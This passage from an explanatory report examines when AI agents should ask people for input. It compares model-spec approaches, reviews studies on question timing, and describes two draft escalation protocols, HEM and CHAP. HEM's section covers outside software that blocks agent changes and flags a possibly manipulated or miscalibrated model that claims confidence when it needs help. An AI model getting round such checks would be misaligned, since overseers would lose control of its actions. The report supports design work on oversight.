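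A practical test is whether an action depends on an assumption. In the earlier choice between staging and production, the agent could write the documentation but not install the website, because installing it would mean assuming which environment to use.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions is expected to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. One way to do both is to choose steps the user can undo, such as editing a copy of a file instead of the original.

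Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude, its model, to understand its situation well enough to write any rules Anthropic might come up with, and to find the best action where such rules would fail. The constitution also keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

OpenAI's approach gives the model a specific check to make before it acts, and a later reader of the record can see whether it did. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for cases nobody foresaw, such as when the person who usually answers a question is in hospital, but makes it harder to tell afterwards whether Claude should have asked. Both approaches depend on the model recognising that something is missing.

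### Do models ask at the right moments?

Counting a model's questions is easier than judging their timing. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, as one would hope, but that doesn't show whether its questions were necessary or came early enough.

Gulati and colleagues (2026), whose study is reviewed in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, found that the value of a clarification depends on what information is missing and how far the agent has got when the answer arrives. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried having one part of the system look for gaps in the instructions and another write the code. This could help when an agent is too focused on its task to notice that information is missing.

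*When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes an experiment with real models on a related skill, recognising whether a search has found the answer. The researchers gave purchasing tasks to agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each search returned six documents, most or all of them misleading, such as drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. The agents recognised the answer all 91 times it appeared and rejected all 276 sets of documents that didn't contain it.

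That is a perfect score, but the researchers had designed the documents so that a careful reader could tell. A separate policy decided when the agents would ask, and a script played the human. The experiment supports letting an agent search while its question is unanswered, at least when the records are clear. It doesn't test whether a model would ask at a sensible time on its own.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism: freeze and ask

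Two proposed protocols would standardise what happens when an agent needs a person. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes the stricter one. Sato works at MyAuberge, a company with a hotel booking system. Under HEM, software outside the agent controls every change the agent makes, for example to a booking. The software blocks further changes and sends a request to a person if an action exceeds the agent's authority, company policy requires a human decision, or the agent reports that it is unsure.

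The request must include:

- what triggered it
- the agent's goal, the action it wants to take and how confident it is, if the agent has declared them
- the current state of the booking, and what the agent could do next if the person approves
- the people to contact, in order, and how long each has to respond

The person can approve, approve with conditions, order a different action, end the session or ask for more time. If the agent is running out of budget, the person can also increase it. The software still blocks any action that company policy forbids, even if the person approves it.

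While it waits, the agent may read records and plan, but it may not change anything. This is safer than letting the agent continue, but loses much of the benefit of asking early. The draft is unclear about whether the ban covers the whole session or only the booking in question. One rule blocks all changes in the session, while another treats each booking separately, which would let the agent work on other bookings.

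Each person has at least 60 seconds, the same as Claude Code's timer in July. The organisation must decide in advance what happens if they don't reply:

| Default on silence | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| Ask the next person | Only while someone is left on the list |
| Suspend the work | None; also the standard choice when nobody on the list has replied |
| End the session | None |
| Approve the action | Only if policy allows the action, and never for actions classed as high-value or for cases in which policy required a human decision |

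With three people on the list and ten minutes each, the list runs out after 30 minutes, plus up to 30 seconds for each of the two hand-overs. Each person may also ask for one extension of up to ten minutes, which brings the maximum to 61 minutes. The work is then suspended until somebody restores it by hand, and there is no time limit for doing so. If a message can't be delivered, the software moves on to the next person immediately.

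HEM also tries to detect approval fatigue. In a hypothetical example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. After the 40th approval, the software detects that the approver's decision time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three. It blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute break. This should prevent careless approvals, but the remaining requests have to wait, including any urgent ones. Sending fewer requests would avoid both problems.

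In an earlier version from June, Sato argued that a badly calibrated or manipulated model may sound confident just when it needs help. Triggers such as a legal violation or an exhausted budget must therefore work even if the agent has expressed no doubt. If one fires when the agent has reported no uncertainty, the software records the mismatch, and repeated mismatches should prompt a review of the agent. This avoids relying on the model's judgement, but only for problems that the software can measure.

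HEM is far from being a standard. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and no IETF group backed the June version. The September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it. Sato had to restore several sections that had gone missing from a previous version, including the rules on time limits. An older proposal, *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), would have let agents ask people to confirm or refuse an action, but it expired in April 2026.

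### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol: ask and state the default

The second proposal treats most questions as a normal part of work. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a shared workspace that permanently logs what people and agents do. An agent in the middle of a task can send a short question, called a whisper, with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies.

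Suppose a customer has two open orders and asks to cancel one without saying which, so the agent asks a member of staff to choose. If nobody answers in time, cancelling neither order and writing to the customer does little harm, but cancelling the more recent order may cancel the wrong one. CHAP requires a default action for when no answer comes but lets whoever sets up the system choose it, so following the protocol doesn't guarantee that the default is safe.

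An agent can also formally decline to decide. It gives a reason, such as too little evidence, conflicting policies or missing authority, and the system passes the decision to a suitable person or group. The system logs this separately from a time-out so that nobody later mistakes an unanswered question for a deliberate choice, as happened when Cursor recorded silence as a skip.

CHAP's rules for passing on work could help with a different failure, where every agent in a team notices a problem and assumes another will report it. Each task has a named assignee. At the end of a shift, a hand-over lists each task's status, its next action and anything blocking it, and the work moves only once the recipient accepts. A problem can still go unreported if nobody has turned it into a task.

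Shahid and colleagues work for Brightbeam AI, which has published CHAP as a version 0.2 draft with two working implementations. They consider it ready for experiments and early pilots but not stable enough for a formal standard, and they list independent implementations and trials in real workplaces as future work. They also acknowledge that the protocol can't stop a person from approving something without reading it.

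### Calling before the time is up

A window sets the latest time for a call, so an agent may call sooner. One reason to call early is that people take time to respond and may be about to leave. An agent that realises at 5.30 pm that it will need a decision should ask then, even if it has two hours of other work, because the user may be gone by 7.30.

A limited budget is another reason to ask early. In Sato's example, an agent has 45,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) left and must research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. The whole job needs 95,000 tokens, including 40,000 for the research and 20,000 for the report. If the agent says nothing, it finishes the research and runs out a quarter of the way through the report. If it asks at the start, the user can settle for the research alone, pay for more tokens, or wait seven hours for the budget to reset. Sato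 therefore advises agents to raise such problems while they are planning.

Calling a human early also helps if mistakes build on each other. Yan and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2026) in which models became less accurate after researchers inserted wrong steps into the models' earlier work. Larger models had the same weakness, but models tested with extended reasoning did not, so this reason to call early may matter less as such models become standard. Yan and colleagues also cite studies which found that human feedback helped models repair code, but that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside help didn't improve.

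The main objection to always asking is that people's attention is limited. In the simulations in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, always asking cost 6 per cent more than the best policy when the person was always available, but 60 per cent more when they were available a quarter of the time. Waiting to ask can be nearly as wasteful. When the person was always available, agents that worked until they were stuck and then searched once before asking cost 56 per cent more than the best policy.

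An early question may also be a poor one. An agent that hasn't yet looked at the files can ask only "What should I do?" Ten minutes later, it might ask the user to choose between two repairs, which is quicker to answer and harder to misunderstand. If the agent has to stop working when it asks, as under HEM, each early call also uses up working time.

These objections are weakest when the agent has learned that it can't solve the problem alone. Suppose the online shop's agent from the start of this report discovers at 2:03 that the payment fault is in the customer records, which it may not touch. It has seven minutes left, but nothing it is allowed to do in that time will help. If the engineer again takes fifteen minutes to respond and fix the fault, calling at once restores payments at 2:18 instead of 2:25.

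The decision is less clear if the agent keeps failing. Suppose it can try one repair a minute and its chances follow the search example above, with a 60 per cent probability that some permitted repair would work. After five failures, the chance that any of the next five attempts succeeds is about 4 per cent. The agent should then call the engineer and keep trying while the engineer logs in, if its attempts don't interfere with the engineer's work.
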